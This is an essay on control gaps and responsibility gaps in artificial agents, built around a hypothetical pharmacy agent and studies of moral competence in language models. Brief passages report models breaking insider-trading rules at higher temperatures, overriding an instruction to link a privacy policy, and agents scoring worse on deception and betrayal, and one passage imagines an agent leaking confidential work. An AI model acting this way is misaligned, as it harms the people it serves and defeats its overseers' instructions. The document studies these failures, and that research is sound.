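# Control gaps in artificial agents: shortfalls in moral control and why they matter before harm occurs

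## Artificial agents, the people behind them, and the conditions of blame

An artificial agent is a human-made system that decides and acts on its own. The term usually brings to mind machines such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but philosophers also apply it to organisations such as companies and states, which people also create and which can decide on a course of action that none of their members favours. When an artificial agent does something bad, people look for someone to blame, and for about twenty years philosophers have mostly asked whether there is always someone to blame. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think philosophers should start instead with control gaps, which are roughly shortfalls in the control that an agent ought to have over what it does. Their proposal relies on a few distinctions between kinds of agent and on a fairly standard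 account of blame.

### Minimal agents and moral agents

A minimal agent has states that work as beliefs, desires or intentions about the world. It reasons from these states to a decision and acts on it. A self-driving car fits this description. Its sensors and software produce something like a belief that a cyclist is ahead, and it has something like the goal of arriving without a collision. Together these make it brake. The car can do all this without grasping that running over a cyclist would be wrong.

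A moral agent can also recognise a moral reason as a reason and act on it. Most adults can do this. Young children have beliefs and aims of their own but cannot fully do it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think minimal agents are better compared to young children than to adults.

It is harder to say whether a corporation itself acts or only its employees do. The usual argument that it does act is that a group can reach a decision that none of its members would have made alone. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, retells an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A three-member committee of an employee-owned firm has to decide whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures, and the cut goes ahead only if a majority answers yes on each of three separate issues. Ann answers no only on the first issue, Ben only on the second and Cas only on the third. Every issue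 passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts pay, although each member thinks that one requirement is unmet and would have opposed the cut. There is therefore a sense in which the decision belongs to the firm and not to any of the members.

Whether the firm is also a moral agent is a separate question. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt as a working hypothesis the common view that autonomous machines are minimal agents and organisations are moral agents. Philosophers dispute the claim about machines, and the claim about organisations may not be true of all of them. A company that responded only to reasons of self-interest would be a minimal agent, no matter how many decent people worked for it.

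### Enablers and operators

Every artificial agent has people behind it, who may be operators or enablers. Operators take a direct part in what the agent decides or does. Enablers make it possible for the agent to decide and act by designing, building, training, maintaining or regulating it.

A fully self-driving car has enablers but no operators. The designers, the software engineers, the manufacturer and the regulator that allows the car on the road all influenced how it behaves, but none of them takes part when it brakes or fails to brake. A construction company has both enablers and operators. A bricklayer acts directly for the company and so is an operator. The scheduler who decides which crew goes where is an enabler inside the company, and the safety regulator is an enabler outside it. One employee may well do both kinds of work, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set that complication aside.

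Many machines are semi-autonomous. A drone that can navigate certain environments but cannot set its own goals, for example, still depends on a human operator. In 2024, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks judged that fully autonomous machines that work well across many areas were rare, if they existed at all. A machine can also gain and lose an operator. A car that returns control to its driver in heavy rain has an operator until the rain stops, which changes whom one would question first after a crash.

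### When someone deserves blame

Responsibility looks forward as well as back. Before the event a person has an obligation to do something; once the moment has passed, she becomes a candidate for praise or blame, depending on whether she did it. On the account that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use, she deserves blame for failing in an obligation only if she meets three conditions:

- She is a moral agent.
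- She had causal control, meaning that she performed the action or caused the result.
- She knew that what she did was wrong or had unacceptable results, or else she should have known.

People who build machines can be blamed for failing to know what they should have known. If an engineer never checked whether a car's sensors work in fog, he is not excused because he didn't know they would fail.

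Philosophers disagree about how to understand these conditions, and their lists vary a little. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks include moral agency as a separate condition, but not freedom. I doubt this difference matters much, since their account still treats coercion as an excuse.

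Even when someone seems to meet the conditions for blame, there may be a defeater, a fact that removes the blame. There are three kinds. A justification is a weightier obligation that overrides the one the person failed to meet. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his mother suddenly needs urgent care, he does nothing wrong. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but something about the situation removes the blame, as when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial and she had no way to tell. An exemption concerns the agent and would hold in any situation. A small child who hurts a playmate, for example, has not yet acquired enough moral control to be a candidate for blame.

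Minimal agents are exempt from blame for the same reason as the child. If a self-driving car kills someone, any blame must fall on people, and they may have excuses.

### The responsibility gap

Under a familiar rule, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The rule is based on the idea that responsibility follows control, and that an operator who knows what the device will do controls it.

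A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to steer. It falls into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle's route depended partly on data it gathered on Mars. An adaptive lift raises the same difficulty if it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor and he misses an important meeting. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to take responsibility for what they do, and that it would be unjust to hold people responsible anyway. He also thinks society cannot give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot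 handle tasks like traffic control or automated diagnosis.

One of Matthias's own cases does not fit this conclusion well. The programmers of a lung-cancer detector made missed cancers highly improbable but did much less to prevent false alarms. They could not foresee which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they could foresee that some would. In a footnote about lifts, Matthias sets this kind of statistical knowledge aside because a good average does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but people routinely blame a driver for knowingly taking too high a risk, whether or not he could have predicted the particular crash. Matthias may be right that the programmers did the best they could. If so, they took a reasonable risk, and it is not obvious that anyone should be blamed for a false alarm.

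Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the worry to war. In his central case an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error; perhaps the system calculated that prisoners would cost too much to guard. Sparrow considers who should stand trial:

- The programmers might have disclosed that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who deploy it take over the responsibility. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
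- The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since officers who order artillery fire are responsible for shells that land off target. But a shell does not choose its target. The more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.
- The machine could be responsible only if it were possible to punish it, which on Sparrow's view requires that it can suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling. He believes that machines never will.

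He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He also holds that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

This argument depends heavily on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow grants that the weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go awry, so the usual rules could cover them. He also accepts that negligent programmers can be blamed.

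Philosophers who study organisations had already encountered a similar puzzle. On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. As Da Silva recounts, following Pettit, the official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Pettit proposed holding the company itself responsible.

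Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define such a gap as existing if and only if (1) blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did and (2) no human can be blamed for it.

Without clause (1), every piece of bad luck would count as a gap. Matthias mentions a technician who steers an ordinary Mars vehicle from Earth, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame for that, but it is not a gap. Clause (2) requires that nobody be to blame, not merely that it be hard to find out who is. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up on accident reports, and investigators found it hard to blame any single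 person. Still, many of those involved could have acted differently, so the fault was spread among them. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes a separate term, "epistemic responsibility gap", for the problem of identifying who is to blame.

Da Silva defines the gap less strictly, as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the amount that seems due according to robust intuitions. This definition allows for partial gaps, where some people bear some blame but less than the disaster seems to warrant. The ferry case probably fits this description better than the two-clause definition. Da Silva's definition also relies more on intuitions, which is a drawback if people judge how much blame is due by imagining a human in the machine's place.

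Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that there are no responsibility gaps in the two-clause sense, and that the troubling cases instead involve a lack of control. The question is then whether the agent has the control it should have, and one can ask this before anyone is harmed.

### An invented example: the pharmacy agent

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy company uses a software agent that approves 2 million repeat prescriptions a year. About 100 of them, or one in 20,000, carry a free-text note that the patient has refused further medicine. The agent reads only coded fields, such as the drug, the dose and the date of the last supply, so it never responds to these notes and approves the prescriptions as it would any others.

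Real systems do similar work. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

The invented agent is a minimal agent. Its entry that a renewal is due works as a belief, and issuing due renewals works as a goal, but a patient's refusal does not affect what it does. Its enablers include the developers who chose which fields it reads, the managers who deployed it and the regulator who permits it. In the basic version of the case, nobody else takes part in an approval, so there are no operators.

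Suppose that the agent approves one of the 100 orders. The agent itself is exempt from blame. Whether a developer is to blame depends above all on whether she knew, or should have known, that refusals end up in free text. The numbers don't show this, nor do they show whether anyone comes to harm, since one patient may take tablets that she had meant to stop and another may leave the packet on the counter. The developer could not have predicted which orders would carry such a note, but she could have estimated from a count of past notes that there would be about 100 a year.

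## Moral control: responding to moral reasons, or acting as if one did

Nothing in the pharmacy agent responds to the patient's refusal, so it approves the order. A human pharmacist who read the note would take the refusal as a reason to stop, and would normally stop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call these two abilities together moral control. An agent has moral control if it is receptive to moral reasons in its thinking and reactive to them in its actions. They take both terms from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used them in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) to work out what kind of control a person needs before it is fair to blame her.

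### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. Suppose a courier parks her van across an ambulance entrance to save herself a walk. She is receptive if she would see an approaching ambulance as a reason to move the van, and reactive if she would then move it. She can be receptive without being reactive, since she might see that she ought to move the van and still leave it there.

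Strictly speaking, the two abilities belong to the mechanism that produces the action, in this case the courier's ordinary practical reasoning. If a seizure at the wheel had made her block the entrance, the mechanism would have been different and would not have responded to any reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza talk about mechanisms because of a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose somebody has hidden a device in the courier's brain that would force her to stay if she were about to decide to leave. She decides to stay on her own, so the device never does anything. She could not have left, yet she seems as much to blame as any other courier who stays. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by saying that her own reasoning produced the action, and that this reasoning would have responded to reasons if the device had not been there. So they hold the actual mechanism fixed and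 ask what it would do in other situations.

The mechanism also has to be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She comes to see that her choices have effects in the world, accepts that others may fairly blame her for them, and bases this view of herself on suitable evidence. Without this condition, someone could be to blame for acting on a sensible way of reasoning that a neuroscientist had secretly implanted the night before.

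That leaves the matter of how responsive the mechanism must be. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, nobody could be to blame for acting out of weakness of will, since a weak-willed person sees the reason and fails to act on it. If responding to a single reason were enough, however bizarre, then someone would qualify who would move the van only for a man in a yellow hat. Fischer and Ravizza's compromise, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets a different standard for each ability:

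- Receptivity must be regular. The reasons that the courier would recognise have to form a pattern that an outsider can understand, and some of them have to be moral. If she would count a £50 fine as a reason to move but not a £100 fine, something is wrong with her grasp of reasons.
- Reactivity need only be weak. There has to be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and she does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza think one is enough because, in their view, a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

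Critics find this standard too lenient. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man so afraid of going outside that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He seems to meet the standard because he would react to that one reason, but it would be harsh to blame him for missing a wedding next door.

The standard for blame is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the courier knows exactly why she should not block the entrance, but would move her van only for a police officer. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she can be to blame for what happens to the patient in the ambulance. But blaming her does not protect the patient, who needs couriers to move in nearly every situation in which an ambulance arrives. Weak reactivity requires only that she would move in one such situation, even an unlikely one.

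An agent can also be safe without being a candidate for blame. A lift door that reopens when someone's arm is in the way is fairly safe, but nobody would blame it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer the term "moral control" to stay neutral about which kind of control responsibility requires. This seems wise for their purposes, because an agent could have enough control to deserve blame and still have far too little for its job.

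### Emulation and the tracking test

A minimal agent lacks moral control but may still emulate it by acting as if it were responsive to moral reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this requires a mechanism whose output varies with the morally relevant facts in roughly the way that a receptive and reactive agent's conduct would. It does not require ownership, because whether a car regards itself as a fair target of blame does not affect how it behaves towards people.

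A machine can act as if it responded to moral reasons without having anything like a moral concept. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) uses James Moor's example of a cash machine, which shows customers their true balance but contains no representation of honesty. Moor calls it an implicit moral agent. An explicit moral agent has an internal model that ranks its options by how moral they are. The cash machine does not need this model because it meets few kinds of situation, and its makers could decide in advance what it should do in each. That is much harder for a machine that drives through a city or answers letters.

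One way to check for emulation is to ask whether the machine would behave differently if the reason were different. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call this condition tracking and include it in their account of meaningful human control, a design standard for autonomous systems. The pharmacy agent fails this condition because it approves the order whether or not the free-text note contains a refusal.

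Someone still has to decide which reasons a system should track, and whose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) relies on a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close in time to the action and narrow in scope, like a reason to brake now, while distal reasons are further removed and more general, like a plan, a value or an institution's rules. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields exactly when it should, but does not track its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The car would drive the same way if the passenger were in a hurry. It might brake perfectly at every bend of an icy mountain road that it took only because the route was ten minutes shorter.

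Baum, Kiener and colleagues think that this failure becomes more serious when an agent takes many small actions. They imagine a personal agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Each reply could be fine on its own, but together they could give away unpublished work that her group wanted to keep confidential. Checking the replies one at a time would probably not reveal this.

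A machine can track what a person wants without tracking moral reasons. A passenger may want to get home fast whatever the danger to cyclists, and tracking that wish would make a car morally worse. Emulation requires a machine to track the moral reasons that bear on what it does, whether or not its user cares about them.

### Missing a reason, misweighing it, and failing to act on it

An agent can fall short of moral control by missing a reason, giving it the wrong weight, or recognising it without acting on it. The pharmacy agent fails in the first way, and the courier who sees the ambulance and stays put fails in the third. Drunk drivers tend to fail in more than one way, because alcohol impairs both their judgement of what they ought to do and their ability to do it in time.

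An early attempt to build emulated control shows how an engineer might deal with each failure. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe an agent that delivers parcels in a simple grid world, where a narrow bridge connects two shores. People wander about, sometimes fall into the water, and drown after a while if nobody helps. The agent learns by reinforcement, which means trial and error with a reward for good results. If it is rewarded only for fast delivery, it has no reason to stop for a drowning person, or to avoid pushing someone off the bridge who is in its way.

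The researchers therefore add rules that connect facts to duties. If B means that a person is on the bridge and D means that a person is drowning, the agent should learn two rules:

- δ₁: B → wait
- δ₂: D → rescue

The agent should also learn the ranking δ₁ < δ₂, which means rescuing takes priority when it cannot do both. Before each step, a filter called a moral shield determines which duties apply and removes every move that conflicts with them.

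The agent starts with no rules, so at first it misses every moral reason. After a wrong action, a "moral judge" (a human or a program) reports what the agent should have done and why, for example that it should have rescued someone because that person was drowning. The agent then adds this as a rule.

Even with both rules, the agent can misweigh them, and its ranking of them improves only after a mistake. Suppose that one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. Without a ranking, the agent picks one of the two duties at random. If it waits, the judge objects, and from then on the agent ranks rescuing above waiting. If it chooses the rescue, the judge doesn't object and the agent learns nothing, so it will pick at random again the next time it faces this situation.

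The shield prevents the remaining failure, in which the agent recognises a duty to rescue but walks on because the parcel is late. It removes the option of walking on before the agent chooses.

An earlier design was weaker in this respect. Pan and colleagues (2023), whose results Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss, gave an "artificial conscience" to an agent that plays text adventure games. A language model scores how immoral each available action is, and a high score lowers the action's expected reward. A large enough reward can still outweigh this penalty. The agent with the conscience behaved better than the one without it on ten kinds of wrongdoing, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest, without having the data to check, that the conscience learned from examples that did not clearly mark white lies and omissions as wrong. If so, the problem was at least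 partly that the conscience failed to detect a moral reason.

The parcel agent is only a proposal, and Baum, Dargasz and colleagues leave its evaluation to future work. The simulated world also labels the morally relevant facts, so the agent never has to work out from a camera image that someone is drowning, or from a pharmacist's note that a patient has refused. Identifying such facts is likely to be the hard part for many real agents.

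### Whether imitation is enough

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine could make the same choices as a good person and still fall short, because it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare autonomous weapons to a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people he hates. He may shoot only legitimate targets, but most people would be uneasy about sending him.

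Véliz's objection in *Moral Zombies* (2021) is that algorithms feel nothing, even though they can behave like moral agents. In her view, an agent that cannot feel pain does not understand what it is to inflict it.

If these arguments work, they show that machines are not moral agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this, since it is their working hypothesis and the reason they speak of emulation. The people around a machine need it to behave reliably. For example, a cyclist needs the car behind her to brake, and if it doesn't, a driver's rich understanding of pain doesn't help her.

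Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, support this reply by comparing artificial agents to companies. Societies hold companies to norms against harm, deception and breaking agreements without assuming a company has a unified mind or moral emotions. Chai and Railton think it is enough that a company can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and gain or lose from its actions. They expect that artificial agents could learn and apply the same norms. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company includes people who have moral emotions, and it may behave well partly because they object when it doesn't.

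The right-reasons objection is more worrying if bad reasons lead to unreliable conduct. People distrust the racist soldier largely because they suspect that he would behave differently if the enemy surrendered, or if nobody was watching. The tracking test covers this suspicion, because it is about what he would do in other situations. The remaining objection is that it matters why someone was killed, even if the killer would have acted properly in every situation. Perhaps the reasons do matter in war, but it is harder to see why they would matter in a pharmacy, where the patient mainly wants the agent to take notice when she refuses a drug.

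### Tests of language models

Many recent artificial agents run on large language models, which can discuss moral questions fluently. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating such models as people, current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Acting as if one responded to moral reasons requires less, and we can test whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a situation and whether its decisions follow them.

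Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that the usual tests make the first task too easy. A typical test case omits irrelevant detail and uses words like "steal" or "lie", which leaves the model less to notice for itself, as the labels do for the parcel agent. They ran two experiments to see how much difference this makes.

In the first, six language models and a group of lay people answered five questions about 12 published cases: which features mattered morally, how much, why, what followed overall, and what further information might be relevant. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one in each. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question.

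For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished everyday stories, removing morally loaded language and placing the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model) did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. Models and people did not differ significantly in giving reasons or drawing a conclusion.

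The gaps are smaller than they may sound. The researchers give each model a score β and set the lay people's score at zero. The estimated chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then 1/(1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o's score of 0.33 for identifying features in the first experiment means that judges would choose its answer about 58% of the time. Claude's score of −0.35 in the second experiment means that they would choose its answer about 41% of the time.

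There are other reasons for caution:

- The scores are relative to the human answers. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case from several, but used each model's first attempt. If the people in the second experiment simply wrote better answers, that would explain part of the reversal.
- GPT-4o helped to rewrite the new cases, and it was also one of the models that held up on them.
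- Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the lay people. Either they have no special eye for what matters in everyday cases, or the judges could not tell.
- Most of the six models are now old.

The experiments also examine only what a model writes about a case, so at best they measure something like receptivity. A model might describe a situation well and then act badly in it. It might also produce text that looks like moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem.

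Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested decisions instead. They put nine models, all but one of them newer than those in the earlier experiments, in charge of simulated jobs, each of which ends in a single choice:

- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should intervene at once.
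- A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, who has already declined an upgrade because of her budget.
- An agent for a financial service can answer a customer's question about data policies directly, or send a link to the privacy policy as its instructions prefer.

Both choices are defensible in each case, so the researchers did not grade the choice itself. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant content and at five levels of stakes, then ran each model 100 times on every combination. This in effect applies the tracking test in both directions, since a decision may change with the stakes but should not change with the wording alone.

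Rewording the same situation, with the same stakes, changed how often models chose a given action. The largest shift was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

The models also responded to the stakes, mostly sensibly. Claude Sonnet recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it came to half the customer's monthly pension. To detect wavering, the researchers divided the net change in a model's rate from the lowest stakes to the highest by the total size of the changes between levels. Apart from a correction for noise, a model that never reverses direction scores 1. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9. GPT-5.4 did reverse, recommending the plan less and less often up to the fourth level and then more often at the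 fifth.

It is unclear how bad the effect of wording is. If both options are defensible, a model that lets a trivial difference decide between them may not wrong anyone, and people who are torn sometimes do the same. The results are more informative when the researchers added facts that settled the matter, so that everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet chose that option in only a little over 70% of runs. In some of the other runs, it insisted on giving the customer specific details, even though the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. This looks like misweighing, since the model responded to the value of openness but gave too little weight to everything else. GPT-5.4 chose correctly every time in the settled versions of this scenario, although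 its decisions in the unsettled ones were erratic.

Fischer and Ravizza's advice to hold the mechanism fixed applies here too, because changing a model's settings can make it behave like a different mechanism. Libert and colleagues also ran an insider-trading scenario at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular instructions, tools and settings, and may not hold if an operator changes any of them.

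Libert and colleagues suggest that agents based on language models are not currently the kind of thing to which alignment, the project of making AI systems follow human values or intentions, can meaningfully apply. Three scripted scenarios with one yes-or-no decision each are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Their data do give good reason to distrust a test that uses a single wording or scenario. For example, on a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the financial service.

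## The control gap and the level of control required

A cash machine has no concept of honesty and the pharmacy agent has no concept of a patient's refusal, but only the pharmacy agent seems to lack something it ought to have. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this kind of lack a control gap, which an agent has exactly if its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate".

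In the conditions for blame, causal control meant only that the agent performed the action or caused the result. The pharmacy agent has plenty of control in that sense but still fails the tracking test. The definition therefore makes most sense if causal control is how an agent's behaviour actually depends on its situation, and the required moral control is how that behaviour would depend on it if the agent responded to moral reasons as well as it should. One can then compare the two in each situation. The pharmacy agent falls short wherever a free-text note contains a refusal.

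The words "have or emulate" extend the definition to both moral agents and minimal agents, so the pharmacy agent's inability to understand why refusals matter is not a defect. Companies can have control gaps too, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention an organisation that has grown quickly but still has the management structure of a much smaller one.

The word "should" makes the required level of control depend on what the agent is doing. A man who has drunk six pints is equally impaired on his sofa and in his car, but he needs to judge quickly what he owes to a cyclist only when he is driving. A chess program that plays only against itself affects nobody, so it has no moral control to emulate.

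### From control to risk

The definition does not settle how much control is enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks approach this question through the case of the drunk driver. One explanation of what is wrong with his driving is that his response to moral reasons is impaired. They suspect that this explanation may not carry over to minimal agents, and they don't want to judge machines by a human model without good grounds. So they focus instead on the excessive risk he poses to other people.

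They contrast him with a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She is not to blame for the accident, and they take this to show that the risk was acceptable, however terrible the result. They conclude that an agent has a control gap if and only if it "poses risks to others that are morally unacceptable", where the acceptable level may differ between types of agent.

Control gaps were linked to risk before the 2024 definition. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) started from the morally acceptable level of risk and called a machine's failure to meet it a control gap. They then inferred that such a machine has less control than it should emulate. The 2024 paper defines a control gap as the shortfall in control itself and uses risk to explain why the shortfall matters. This report calls the 2023 account the risk reading and the 2024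 account the reasons reading.

The example of the sober driver leaves unclear what "risk" means. Suppose a car's sensors gradually fail in sea air, and nobody could have known this before the first crashes. Those crashes were blameless, but the maker could hardly call the risk acceptable once it found out. Whether the cars had a control gap all along depends on whether "risk" means how often they would in fact crash or how often anyone could have expected them to.

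### Testing the two readings on the pharmacy agent

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "exactly if" in both formulations, so the two ought to pick out the same agents. Suppose that the pharmacy company compares its agent with human pharmacists and finds the following (invented) numbers of mistakes per 100,000 orders:

| | Human pharmacists | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug sent | 10 | 2 |
| Refusal missed | 0.5 | 5 |
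| Total | 10.5 | 7 |

There are 5 refusals in every 100,000 orders. The agent misses all of them, and the pharmacists miss one in ten. Over the company's 2 million orders a year, the agent makes 140 mistakes where pharmacists would make 210.

If the acceptable level of risk is the human total, and all mistakes count equally, the agent's risk is below that level and it has no gap on the risk reading. It still has a gap on the reasons reading, because it never responds to a patient's refusal, which is a moral reason.

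Giving the two kinds of mistake different weights can make the two verdicts agree in this case, but not in general, because the agent is equally unable to recognise refusals whatever the weights. Let w be how bad a missed refusal is compared with a wrong drug. The pharmacists' score is then 10 + 0.5w and the agent's is 2 + 5w, so the agent does worse if w exceeds 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Someone who cares mainly about physical harm will probably choose a lower number, since a wrong drug can kill and an unwanted packet may stay on the counter. Someone who thinks that overriding a refusal wrongs the patient whether or not she takes the tablets might choose a higher one.

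A stricter limit on total mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. If the company allowed only half the human total, or 5.25 mistakes, the agent would fail with 7. But if the developers then eliminated the 2 wrong-drug errors, the agent would pass with 5 and still ignore every refusal.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that "morally unacceptable" never meant "too high in total", and that the risk of ignoring every refusal is unacceptable on its own. That seems right, but the risk reading then needs a list of the kinds of wrong that count separately. The list also has to be detailed enough, because if the company recorded both kinds of mistake as "order wrongly sent", its figures would not show the problem with refusals. The natural way to draw up the list is to ask which moral reasons bear on the agent's work, and the reasons reading starts from the same question.

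The reasons reading is incomplete too. Human pharmacists miss a tenth of refusals, and presumably every agent is insensitive to some reason that could matter to its work. If every such failure counted as a control gap, every agent would have one. So the reasons reading needs a list of the reasons an agent must respond to and a tolerable rate of failure for each. The other reading, once complete, has much the same form.

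The two readings may still have different implications for what to do next. On the reasons reading, the company can admit that its agent has a gap and keep using it while the developers fix it, because going back to pharmacists would mean more mistakes. That position is harder to defend on the risk reading, because a risk worth running for now would normally count as acceptable, and so would not be a gap.

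Veluwenkamp has since divided the idea of a responsibility gap into two parts. One is about identifying the culprit, and he calls the other a "control misalignment". "Misalignment" arguably suits the pharmacy agent better than "gap", since the agent is more careful than a pharmacist about drugs and much less careful about refusals.

### The human benchmark

The obvious benchmark for an acceptable level of control is what people achieve now. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry said that licensing automated driving could not be justified unless it was expected to cause less harm than human drivers. People in the car industry call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept it as necessary but not sufficient.

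It is also hard to apply, because one has to decide which humans to compare with. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with the statistically average driver, who has a twelve-year-old car and is sometimes out in snow and sometimes impaired. The type of road alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

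Koopman and Widen describe a subtler problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose that automated cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than ordinary ones, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking. Each car might still be less safe with the computer driving than with a person driving, and comparing it with the average car would hide this. They cite Goodall's analysis of an automation feature, which estimated that early users had 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

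The pharmacy figures could mislead in the same way. Perhaps the agent sends so few wrong drugs because it has a barcode check that the pharmacists don't have. If pharmacists with that check made only 1 wrong-drug error per 100,000 orders, their total would be 1.5, and the agent's total of 7 would look poor.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not treat the human level of control as enough for machines. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, objected that an employee's good record does not make his wrongdoing an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replied, in part, that machines may have to meet a higher standard than people.

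### A stricter standard for machines

They argue for a higher standard because we might forgive flaws that come with being human, but not similar flaws that a machine need not have. A pharmacist may overlook a note at the end of a ten-hour shift because people get tired, whereas the agent overlooks notes because nobody gave it access to them.

The public may want much more than parity. Koopman and Widen cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. For the pharmacy, a fivefold improvement means 2.1 mistakes per 100,000 orders and a hundredfold improvement about one per million, and the agent is far from both levels.

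The main argument against a strict standard is that it keeps a worse system in use. If the company withdraws its agent because 7 mistakes are too many, it goes back to the system that made 10.5. Kalra and Groves, whose work Koopman and Widen discuss, argued on similar grounds for deploying automated cars once they are 10% better than human drivers.

This argument is strongest when the only choice is between the machine as it is and no machine. Usually the machine can also be improved. Suppose the agent passes every order that has a free-text note to a pharmacist, who reads the note and misses one refusal in ten, as before. If nothing else changes, there are 2 wrong-drug errors and 0.5 missed refusals, or 2.5 mistakes in total. There seems to be little reason to accept 7 mistakes if they can be reduced to 2.5 at a modest cost. A strict standard is more plausible where such fixes exist than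 where the machine is already about as good as anyone can make it.

### Limits on particular wrongs

Koopman and Widen give two hypothetical cases in which a drop in deaths would probably not satisfy people. In one, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

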